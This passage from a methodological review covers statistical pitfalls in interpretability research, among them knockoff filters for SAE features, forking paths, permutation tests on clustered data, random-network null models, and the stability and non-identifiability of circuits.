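mean X − XΣ⁻¹D and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D

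where D is a diagonal matrix that sets how far each knockoff may differ from its original. For a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, this reduces to multiplying the feature by 1 − s and adding noise with variance 2s − s². The result again has variance 1. At s = 1 the knockoff is an unrelated draw, and near s = 0 it is almost a duplicate that can't serve as a contrast.

The researcher then fits one regression with all features and all knockoffs as predictors and calculates, for each feature, W = |its coefficient| − |its knockoff's coefficient|. If a feature tells nothing about the label beyond what the others tell, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many false ones have W above t. The threshold is the smallest t for which

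(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

with q the target rate. Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and set q to 10%. The threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features can have been below −0.158.

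The method tests whether a feature is associated with the label after accounting for the other 511 features. This is narrower than the paper's description of the 129 selected features as real and the rest as noise or spurious correlation. If two features carry exactly the same information about sentiment, both are null under the method's definition, because neither adds anything to the other. SAEs often split one concept over several features, so some of the 383 unselected features may well encode sentiment.

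The guarantee also depends on how well the bell-curve model fits the features. SAE features are zero on most inputs and never negative, whereas knockoffs drawn from a bell curve are almost never exactly zero. One of the top ten discoveries was active on only 5% of sentences. Its knockoff is easy to tell from the original, so the two aren't interchangeable, and W need not be symmetric when the feature is irrelevant. Candès and colleagues report some robustness to a misjudged distribution, but one would have to check whether that holds for features this sparse, for example by generating labels that depend on a known set of features.

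Some of Enkhbayar's supporting evidence is circular. He selected features by their W, then reports that the selected features have a higher average W than the rejected ones, with an effect size of 1.79 standard deviations. The same calculation on the top quarter of bell-curve noise gives about 2.7. He also writes that researchers can report "at most 10%" of the 129 as false, but the rate is an average over repetitions. Finally, he interprets the most negative values of W as misleading features, though the method assumes that chance produces such values and uses them to count errors.

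The labels in this study came from people, and the calculation never uses Pythia's outputs. A feature can track sentiment perfectly without the network using it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measures how much the two can differ. The study used four pairs of models and SAEs, with 7,063 prompts for choosing features and another 1,755 for testing interventions. For features that passed a Benjamini–Hochberg screen, the effect of nudging the feature was typically 3 to 5% of what a regression on natural text predicted. When single features were switched off, the regression predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 17 to 35% of cases, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. A calculation from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive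 the output is to each activation, predicted it correctly in 91 to 97%.

In their example, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the averages show the same pattern. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a list of associated features more trustworthy, but only as evidence of association. Showing that the network uses those features requires interventions, which are a new family of tests.

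### Comparisons nobody counts

The family of comparisons is usually larger than the number of tests in the paper. Suppose a team considers four layers, three similarity cut-offs for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, three numbers of sentence groups and five prompts for the model that labels sentences. That makes 180 versions of one analysis, and the paper will normally describe one. Versions the team didn't run also belong to the family if the team would have chosen them had the results looked odd. Statisticians call this problem the garden of forking paths.

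Published interpretability work involves many such choices, including the similarity cut-off in *Thought Anchors*, the number of sentence groups in *Thought Branches* and the number of operators in *ReasonOps*. These choices are all defensible, but readers can't tell how much the results would change under other defensible choices. Yan and colleagues did rerun their pipeline with other layers, model sizes and scoring methods, and found similar pass rates.

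The choice of judge may matter most. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompts, then used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They treated the conclusions from human labels as correct. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where human labels did show an effect, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases.

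Those figures describe what a dishonest researcher could do. An honest one who picked a single reasonable combination would still reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. For p-values near .05, the error rate approached 70%. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so careful prompting offers little protection. The labels covered topics like political ideology and humour. Labelling a sentence as a plan or a calculation may be easier, but a judge's systematic mistakes don't average out over more rollouts, and no correction for multiple tests removes them. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone held false positives to around 10%, well below the rate from mixing human and model labels without a statistical correction.

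AI agents that analyse data make this harder to track. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which agents analysed the same dataset to test the same hypothesis, and their conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. An AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports sound, so checking each analysis on its own doesn't reveal this variation. About a third of the 1,120 analysis choices the researchers recovered didn't fit the list they had drawn up in advance.

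A team can make its choices on pilot traces and then keep them fixed, ideally with a written plan. If it wants to keep several versions, the test on the maximum statistic can cover them all. On each shuffle, the team runs all 180 versions and records the largest result. This takes a lot of computing but no new rollouts. It corrects for every version on the list, but not for any that people tried and forgot to list.

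### Why the top-ranked item is overstated

Choosing the largest of many noisy estimates favours those that noise has inflated. If a model gets the answer right half the time, and we run 100 rollouts from just before each sentence of a 144-sentence trace and 100 from just after, each difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 7.1 percentage points. Even if no sentence has any effect, the largest of the 144 differences will be about 2.85 standard errors, or 20 points. With 20 rollouts on each side it would be about 45 points, and with 1,000 about 6.

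The exaggeration remains even when the effects are real. If the true effects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25) and the noise variance is 50, a sentence with a measured effect of 20 points has a true effect of 20 × 25/(25 + 50), or about 7 points, on average. This formula assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. If most sentences have no effect and a few have large ones, it shrinks the estimates for those few too much.

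Importance scores based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence are also biased upwards when the true score is zero, because they can't be negative. For an outcome with two values, noise alone produces an average score of roughly half of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rollouts in the two groups being compared. With 100 original rollouts, this is about 0.015 for 50 usable replacements and 0.055 for 10. Sentences that the model nearly always rewrites with the same meaning have few usable replacements, so this bias alone can make them seem more important than others.

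Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) show this noise in real traces in *Forking Fast*. They resampled two small models on 100 multiple-choice questions, 200 times per possible next word at every position (every sentence for the reasoning model), and 1,000 times for two of the questions. With 20 samples per position, the distribution of answers jumps from word to word, which looks like repeated real changes in the model's answer. With 1,000, it is smooth except at a few points where it really does change suddenly. The disagreement between independent sets of samples fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of their size, as expected from pure sampling noise.

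*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which introduced this kind of analysis, used 30 samples and reported that 10 to 20 gave a similar number of change points, though not necessarily the same ones. Bigelow and colleagues propose detecting the sudden changes first and then averaging neighbouring positions between those changes. With 30 samples, this works about as well as having three times as many. However, the method's nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 48 to 64% of the time, and at the largest jumps it did slightly worse than the raw data.

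The more dependable remedy is to measure the top-ranked sentence again. Screening 144 sentences at 100 rollouts each takes 14,400 rollouts, and running another 1,000 on each side of the top-ranked sentence adds 2,000. The new estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points and is free of the selection effect if the researcher excludes the original rollouts. For a claim about a type of sentence, the second measurement also has to use new problems.

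## What should a finding be compared with?

A result can hold up after a correction for multiple comparisons and a second measurement and still mean little if the researcher compared it with too weak a baseline. In *Thought Anchors*, disabling the suspected attention heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, but disabling the control heads lowered it by 26.8. Only the 9.6-point difference is evidence about the suspected heads in particular.

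Random guessing is usually a weak comparison. A probe beats guessing whenever the activations carry any information about the label. They nearly always do, because they depend on the text, and the text tends to contain some clue about the label. A better comparison is a null model, which is a system or dataset built to lack the claimed mechanism. The researcher runs the same analysis on it and sees how much of the result remains.

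### The permutation test

The simplest null model is the real dataset with its labels shuffled. Suppose a probe reads a model's activations and predicts which rollouts will succeed, with an AUROC of 0.70. The researcher shuffles the success labels, retrains the probe, tests it in the same way and records the AUROC. Any earlier step that used the labels, such as choosing the best layer, has to be part of the repetition. After B shuffles, the p-value is

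p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where b is the number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one.

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real arrangement of labels is one of the possible arrangements. If the labels had nothing to do with the activations, the real result would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in a ranking of all results. It would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. That is about .048 with 20 shuffles and .0099 with 100.

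*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) describes what goes wrong when researchers use b/B instead, as many genetics programs did. With 20 shuffles, b/B is at most .05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases (9.5%). The error is much worse with many tests. A researcher who runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes should expect about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests.

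### Shuffling clustered data

Shuffling has to take clusters into account because a permutation test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, every shuffled arrangement was as likely as the real one. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) give the general rule that shuffling should use only rearrangements that keep the original dependence between observations.

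Shuffling single rollouts instead of whole prompts can produce many false positives. Suppose ten prompts contain a hint and ten don't, each prompt has 50 rollouts, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. Shuffling single rollouts mixes each prompt's rollouts across both groups, so the standard deviation of the shuffled differences is too small by a factor of √15.7, or about 4. If the hint has no effect, a test at the 5% level will then give a false positive about 62% of the time. Shuffling whole prompts avoids this, and 20 prompts allow 184,756 arrangements, which is enough for the test.

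In *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013) measured the same problem on simulated brain scans. The scans were pure noise, but neighbouring time points had similar signals and usually the same label. Shuffling single labels gave too many false positives, while shuffling whole blocks of labels gave the correct rate of 5%. A classifier could easily reach 60 to 70% accuracy on this noise, although the average was 50%. Schreiber and Krekelberg therefore describe chance as a distribution of values and recommend plotting its 95th percentile alongside the result.

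Another simulation, in *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging*, had 420 time points and only a moderate correlation of 0.4 between successive ones. Shuffling single time points produced at least one false finding in 81% of the simulated experiments, against an intended 5%. Shuffling blocks of 20 time points reduced this to 5.4%. Tokens in a reasoning trace are much like these time points, since neighbouring activations are similar and often share a label.

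### Probes on random networks

A researcher can also randomise the network and keep the labels unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports three such experiments. In each, the researchers trained linear probes on every layer of a trained language model and of 100 copies whose weights were partly or wholly random.

The first experiment used BERT, an early language model from Google, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes classified reviews as positive or negative from each layer's activations, averaged over the sentence. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the probes on random networks at any layer. At the .05 level, this means that for each layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT or better.

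A random network can do this because it still gives every word its own list of numbers. The average of these lists over a sentence roughly records which words the sentence contained, and a probe can learn that "awful" tends to occur in negative reviews. So a successful sentiment probe on some layer of BERT is not enough to show that training taught BERT to represent sentiment there. But the experiment doesn't rule out such a representation. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and it might have been significant with more sentences or with a task in which single words reveal less.

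In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech in 500 sentences. BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat always guessing the most common part of speech. The other layers didn't beat the random networks. The researchers warn against concluding that those layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already present in the word itself ("the" is always an article) and survives a pass through random layers. The difference between the trained and random networks shows what training contributed, which a comparison with guessing can't isolate.

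The third experiment repeated part of a well-known study of whether language models represent geography. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the places' names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, accounting for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, probably because a place's name often reveals its language. Random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and in the final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among random networks.

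The figure of 25 is strong evidence that the trained layers add something, but it doesn't measure how much. The random networks' results were very similar, so even a small gain in R² amounts to many standard deviations. The experiment also tested a narrower claim than the two BERT experiments did, because a network with trained embeddings already contains part of what the model learned.

Two statistical limits apply to all three. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is .0099. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires p ≤ .0042, so no single layer could have passed it without at least 239 random networks. The trained and random networks also all processed the same texts, so the p-values reflect only variation between random networks. To generalise to other sentences or places, the researchers would also have to resample the texts.

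### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*Dead Salmons* separates four failures that critics of interpretability often lump together. Estimation error, the most familiar, means that the result would change with another random seed or dataset, or that the researcher didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when someone uses a linear probe for a property that the network stores nonlinearly. Non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest problem, means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The last failure is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what they claim. Typically, the researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations, then claims that the network uses that concept.

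More data reduces estimation error but not the other three. Null models mainly help with the mismatch, because they measure how large a score can get when the claimed mechanism is absent.

### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Null model | What stays intact | What a finding that beats it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations, number of labels of each kind | Activations and labels are related |
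| All weights random | Architecture, input text | Training contributed to the result |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Input text, learned representation of single tokens | The trained layers add something |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | Training of that block matters |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Particular neurons or directions matter |
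| Earlier checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Later training contributed |
| Matched random sentences, features or heads | Position, frequency or size, depending on the matching | The chosen items differ from similar ones |

Most of these null models take little compute. Rotating activations or randomising one block takes at most one more pass through the network, and none of the null models requires retraining the language model. But a null model can be useless for a particular method. For example, rotating activations can't test a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights, because the probe learns rotated weights and performs identically.

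How a network is randomised also matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge where each feature was active in other text. For the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate for randomised networks as for trained ones. Accuracy was close to chance only when the researchers replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence of a word.

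Heap and colleagues drew most of their random weights to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. On several measures, the resulting networks were closer to the trained model than its own untrained checkpoint was, probably because training changes the overall size of the weights. A difference between a trained model and its untrained checkpoint may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights.

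One measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did separate trained from random networks. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. So a random network can match a trained one on a common score without having the same kind of features.

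Some null models described as random are partly trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report that SAEs with random components match fully trained SAEs on four standard measures. The scores closest to those of fully trained SAEs come mostly from a version in which each feature's direction starts at random and can then move, as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A direction at exactly 0.8 has a learned component of length 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to its starting point. The best match among 73,728 purely random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space would have a similarity of about 0.1.

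When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that one type of SAE explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Another type's score for editing specific facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Only the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single feature did not fall; in one setting it was 0.70 for both the trained and the fixed version. Among tens of thousands of random features, one will usually correlate with the concept. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on single-feature detection scores, and weaker evidence against the other measures.

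### Three tests for circuits

Researchers who propose a circuit usually show that it reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns this informal check into three hypothesis tests. The paper treats a circuit as a set of connections between a network's components.

Equivalence means that the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the whole model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

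Independence means that nothing relevant remains once the circuit is removed. The researchers remove the circuit and use a permutation test to check whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full model's scores.

Minimality means that the circuit has no superfluous connections. To test for it, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added connections and record how much the score changes. They repeat this many times to measure the effect of removing connections that presumably do nothing. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary unless removing it changes the score more than at least 90% of these random removals do.

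| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into a network by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (variable names in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object ("Mary and John went out") | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

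In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the researcher fails to find a fault. Passing is therefore easier with less data. Suppose a circuit does worse than the model on 75% of inputs, and a researcher tests equivalence on 20 inputs. An exact test at the 5% level rejects the circuit only if it does worse on at least 17 of them, so this faulty circuit would pass about 77% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a fault. The equivalence test can also be too harsh, because it counts how often the model scores higher and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly lower on every input would fail.

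The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three strict tests, but they imitated the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They are clearly not minimal, though, because the researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on how well each imitated the model. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons would mislead its readers.

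Shi and colleagues disabled connections by substituting activations from a similar sentence, a common technique. For the same two tasks, disabling the entire model this way unexpectedly did less damage than disabling only the circuit. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero instead, so a null distribution from random circuits can depend heavily on how the researcher disables connections.

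### Wrong candidates that pass

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* begins with an example from physics. Scientists who simplify a complicated system often require the simplified variables to predict their own future. A description that maps every state to zero meets this requirement perfectly, since zero stays zero, but contains no information about the system. This description passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors such as division by zero.

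The paper has a similar case from interpretability. The researchers fitted a map from one Pythia model's activations to another's. Such a map might be used to show that the two models represent text in corresponding ways. They accepted a map if either R² or CKA (centred kernel alignment) exceeded 0.5 on new text. R² measures how well the map predicts the second model's activations, and CKA is a widely used measure of how similar two sets of activations are.

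They then rotated the map at random, which destroys the correspondence. The median R² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, far worse than always predicting the average. But the rotated map still passed for three of the four pairs of models, because CKA compares the two sets of activations and doesn't involve the map. More data would not have helped, but an intervention distinguished the real map from the rotated one. The researchers changed an activation in the first model, carried the change through the map into the second, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. The correlation between the effects was 0.80 when the researchers used the real map and −0.01 when they used the rotated one.

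A test can also reject every null model and still accept doubtful findings. In the same paper, the researchers linked each SAE feature to the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature fired, and accepted the feature if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features failed, but they were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2, while the strongest real features scored 137 to 187.

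The researchers then removed each accepted feature's contribution from the network and checked whether predictions of the linked token suffered more than other predictions. This was true of 45% of the 405 features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about as often and as strongly. The association with a token is therefore informative, but often it doesn't come with the expected effect. (The team revised the analysis in several ways after a first run had given 46% and 7%, and lists the changes.)

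The removal test may miss real effects, so the other 55% of interpretations are not necessarily false. To check this, the researchers also removed directions that they calculated should matter for predicting the token. In one layer of the larger model, this had the wrong effect 93% of the time, so failing the test there is only weak evidence against an interpretation. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of such directions and supported 40% of the features. When the researchers instead added features where they were normally inactive, 65% of all the features had the expected effect. For 30% of all the features, neither intervention had the expected effect.

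Directions like these are positive controls, cases in which the effect should be present. Besides using a null model to check what a method wrongly accepts, researchers can use positive controls to check what it misses. Korznikov and colleagues built a positive control for SAEs by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common.

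### Is a random network a fair opponent?

One objection to comparing a finding with random networks is that the test is too easy to pass. A result that disappears without training may still have little to do with the proposed mechanism, since training changes the model in other ways too. *Dead Salmons* largely accepts this and calls the comparison a low bar. The comparison is still worth making, because the sentiment probes failed it. The next step for findings that pass is to compare them with a null model that shares more with the trained network, such as one with a single random block or a set of matched features.

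The opposite objection is that a random network is too strict a baseline because, as Heap and colleagues point out, it may preserve or even amplify structure in its input. If so, an SAE that finds interpretable features there could be describing the network correctly, which is a good reason not to call those features illusions. But it doesn't support the claim that a trained model *learned* such features. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants to flag angry messages can use a probe that works equally well on a random network, although counting words would probably be cheaper. Someone who claims that a model developed an internal sense of anger needs to show that the probe works better on the trained network than on a random one.

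For claims about reasoning traces, the null model has to come from the trained model's own rollouts, as in Bulut's comparison of long prefixes with fresh attempts. A random network writes gibberish, so it has no plans or re-checks to compare. To test whether planning sentences matter more than others, a researcher could pair each one with a random sentence of another type from the same tenth of the same trace, choosing partners with a similar number of usable replacements so that both scores have similar noise. The researcher would then average the differences for each problem and apply the same sign-reversal test as for the eight résumés. Ten problems give 1,024 combinations of signs, so if planning sentences score higher on average in all ten, the two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about .002.

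## Would a second sample give the same explanation?

Even if planning sentences score higher than their matched partners on all ten problems, ten other problems might give a different ranking of sentence types. Similarly, a second set of prompts might yield a different circuit. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because it describes the precision of one number, while an explanation usually depends on comparisons among many.

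The difference matters whenever a method turns scores into a list. Suppose a method scores every connection in a network and keeps the top 20. The connections ranked 20th and 21st have true scores of 1.00 and 0.99, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, or about 3%. Even with estimates this precise, the lower-scoring connection gets the higher estimate in about 41% of samples if the errors are independent. Reducing that to 5% would take about 49 times as many prompts.

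### Measuring stability

To measure stability, a researcher reruns the whole method, including every selection step, on a new sample of inputs and compares the two explanations. The cluster bootstrap can replace the new sample when new inputs are hard to obtain.

For circuits and lists of features, the usual comparison is the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 16 of them shared, have an index of 16/24, or 0.67.

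To check whether a ranking of sentence types is reproducible, the researcher can split the prompts at random into two halves, score the sentence types in each half and correlate the scores. Each score uses only half the data, so the correlation r understates how reproducible the full ranking is. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this. A split-half correlation of 0.6 implies about 0.75 for the full dataset.

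When each run sorts items such as sentences into groups, one can count how often two runs agree on whether a pair belongs together. This count should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which is high when there are many groups of similar size, because most pairs are then apart in both runs. Two random groupings into 16 equal groups agree on about 88% of pairs.

### Circuits from resampled data

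*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. A connection's importance is how much the output changes, on average over prompts, when the connection carries activations from an altered prompt. Researchers estimate that average from a sample of prompts, then apply a cut-off to decide which connections belong to the circuit.

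In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the importance scores of connections varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean when the team calculated the scores exactly, and often larger than the mean when they used a common fast approximation. Averaging over many prompts greatly reduces the resulting error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But as in the example above, a 3% error can still change which connections pass the cut-off.

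The team then ran the fast method on 100 bootstrap samples per task, for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The average Jaccard index was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 for freshly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased ones. These averages combine very different cases, as some of the bootstrap results show. Error here is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

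| Model and task | Circuit error | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, matching a verb to a noun | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The perfectly stable circuit in the first row has only one connection. The circuits in the last row are about as stable as those in the second, yet they disagree with the model on 80% of prompts, so a stable circuit can be a bad explanation. When circuits fail to reproduce the behaviour, low overlap among them is poor evidence about how stable good circuits are. The second row is probably the most informative.

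The ways of resampling are also hard to compare. Circuits averaged an error of 0.30 on fresh prompts and 0.15 on paraphrases, but the paraphrase average leaves out the verb task, where Llama's errors were highest. On the five model-task combinations in both averages, the averages are 0.16 and 0.15, respectively. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the error was 0.66 with bootstrapped prompts and 0.15 with fresh ones, so these two conditions probably differed in more than the resampling.

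Changing the method's settings had a larger effect than changing the data. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the greater-than task, six of seven configurations produced circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Two of these circuits, one with 10 connections and the other with 28, shared three. In GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once produced 330 circuits for the same task. Together, these circuits used 464 of the 32,491 possible connections, but only seven appeared in more than 70% of the circuits.

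Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average Jaccard index and the variability of the circuit's error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8. In their own bootstrap results, only the one-connection circuit meets this threshold. They also recommend that researchers vary the settings and the strength of the intervention, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Their experiments cover one family of methods. Their index also counts all connections equally, so it could miss that the important connections are stable when minor ones change from sample to sample.

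### Different circuits, same behaviour

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten filler words, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. The team drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They extracted three circuits per condition in each model, each from new sequences, for 75 in total. Their method removes connections one by one as long as the output barely changes.

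In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands. Same-band pairs overlapped slightly more than different-band pairs in all five models, by 0.013 to 0.032. Someone who compared only the lists of connections could conclude that the models process rare and common words through different mechanisms.

The team then tested what the circuits do. A circuit from one sample kept 99 to 102% of its accuracy on test data from another sample of the same band. To compare bands, they started with the common core, the connections found in all five conditions, and added connections found in only one. The accuracy gain in the other conditions was 81 to 97% of the gain in the condition the added connections came from. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99%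 of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

They also transplanted the model's internal state at the last word from a sequence in one band into a run on a sequence from another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band. The circuits therefore match in what they compute and in the internal state just before the answer, but not in their individual connections.

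These tests could have detected a real difference. The researchers trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token, and confirmed in six networks that the two tasks used different components. The circuits for the two tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

Makou and colleagues have strong evidence that lists of connections exaggerate the differences, but their evidence that no differences exist is weaker. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Band-specific connections also helped their own band by an extra 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The team attributes this advantage to its technique for disabling connections, because the advantage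 disappeared when they set activations to zero. But setting activations to zero left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so any advantage in those models would have been hard to detect.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide these problems. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of any component in the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the common core's accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

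None of the five models' circuits reached an average Jaccard index of 0.8, even within one band. How much overlap is needed depends on the claim. If a paper names a particular connection as part of a mechanism, that connection has to recur, but much less overlap is enough to claim only that the model copies through certain kinds of attention heads. The heads known for copying were concentrated in the common core here. Makou and colleagues advise doing at least three extractions, keeping the connections that appear in most of them, and testing every circuit on every condition before claiming that the mechanisms differ.

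### Two pathways, one output

Some disagreement between explanations would remain even with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability, one of the four failures it distinguishes, and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0.

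The circuit {A} reproduces the network perfectly, because when B is 0 the output equals A, which equals X. The circuits {B} and {A, B} also reproduce it perfectly. Only interventions on one node at a time distinguish the three circuits. The table gives the output when X is 1.

| Intervention | Full network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
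| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More runs can't distinguish the three circuits, because X has only two values and all three are right on both. Each circuit's estimated error stays at exactly zero. Preferring the smallest circuit would discard {A, B}, the only one that passes every intervention. A bootstrap can also give false reassurance, because a method that breaks ties alphabetically would return {A} on every resample, giving a Jaccard index of 1 for an arbitrary choice.

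The example also shows how a pruning method can produce different circuits from similar data. If the method tries removing A first, nothing changes, so it removes A and then has to keep B. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. A researcher who disables one node at a time in the full network would find that disabling either node has no effect.

Reasoning traces can have the same structure. Suppose a model states a plan in sentence 5 and repeats it in sentence 9. If a researcher resamples from sentence 5, the model usually arrives at the plan later anyway. If they resample from sentence 9, sentence 5 still contains the plan. Both sentences therefore score near zero, even if the answer depends entirely on the plan. Sampling ten thousand more continuations from each sentence would only make those near-zero estimates more precise. To measure the plan's effect, the researcher would have to compare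 continuations in which the plan never appears with those in which it does.

Unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability, but Méloux and colleagues caution that limited data or approximation error could also cause the instability. One check is to repeat the bootstrap with larger and larger datasets. If the overlap keeps rising, sampling noise probably caused much of the disagreement. If it levels off well below 1, several explanations may fit equally well.

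In a very small network, researchers can avoid sampling error by checking every candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They also took two algorithms for the same function and looked for places in the network where each might run. They found 159 mappings from an algorithm to groups of neurons, some for each algorithm, that perfectly predicted the effects of interventions. Interventions can rule out some explanations, as in the two-pathway network, but they may leave more than one.

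### Benchmarks that disagree with themselves

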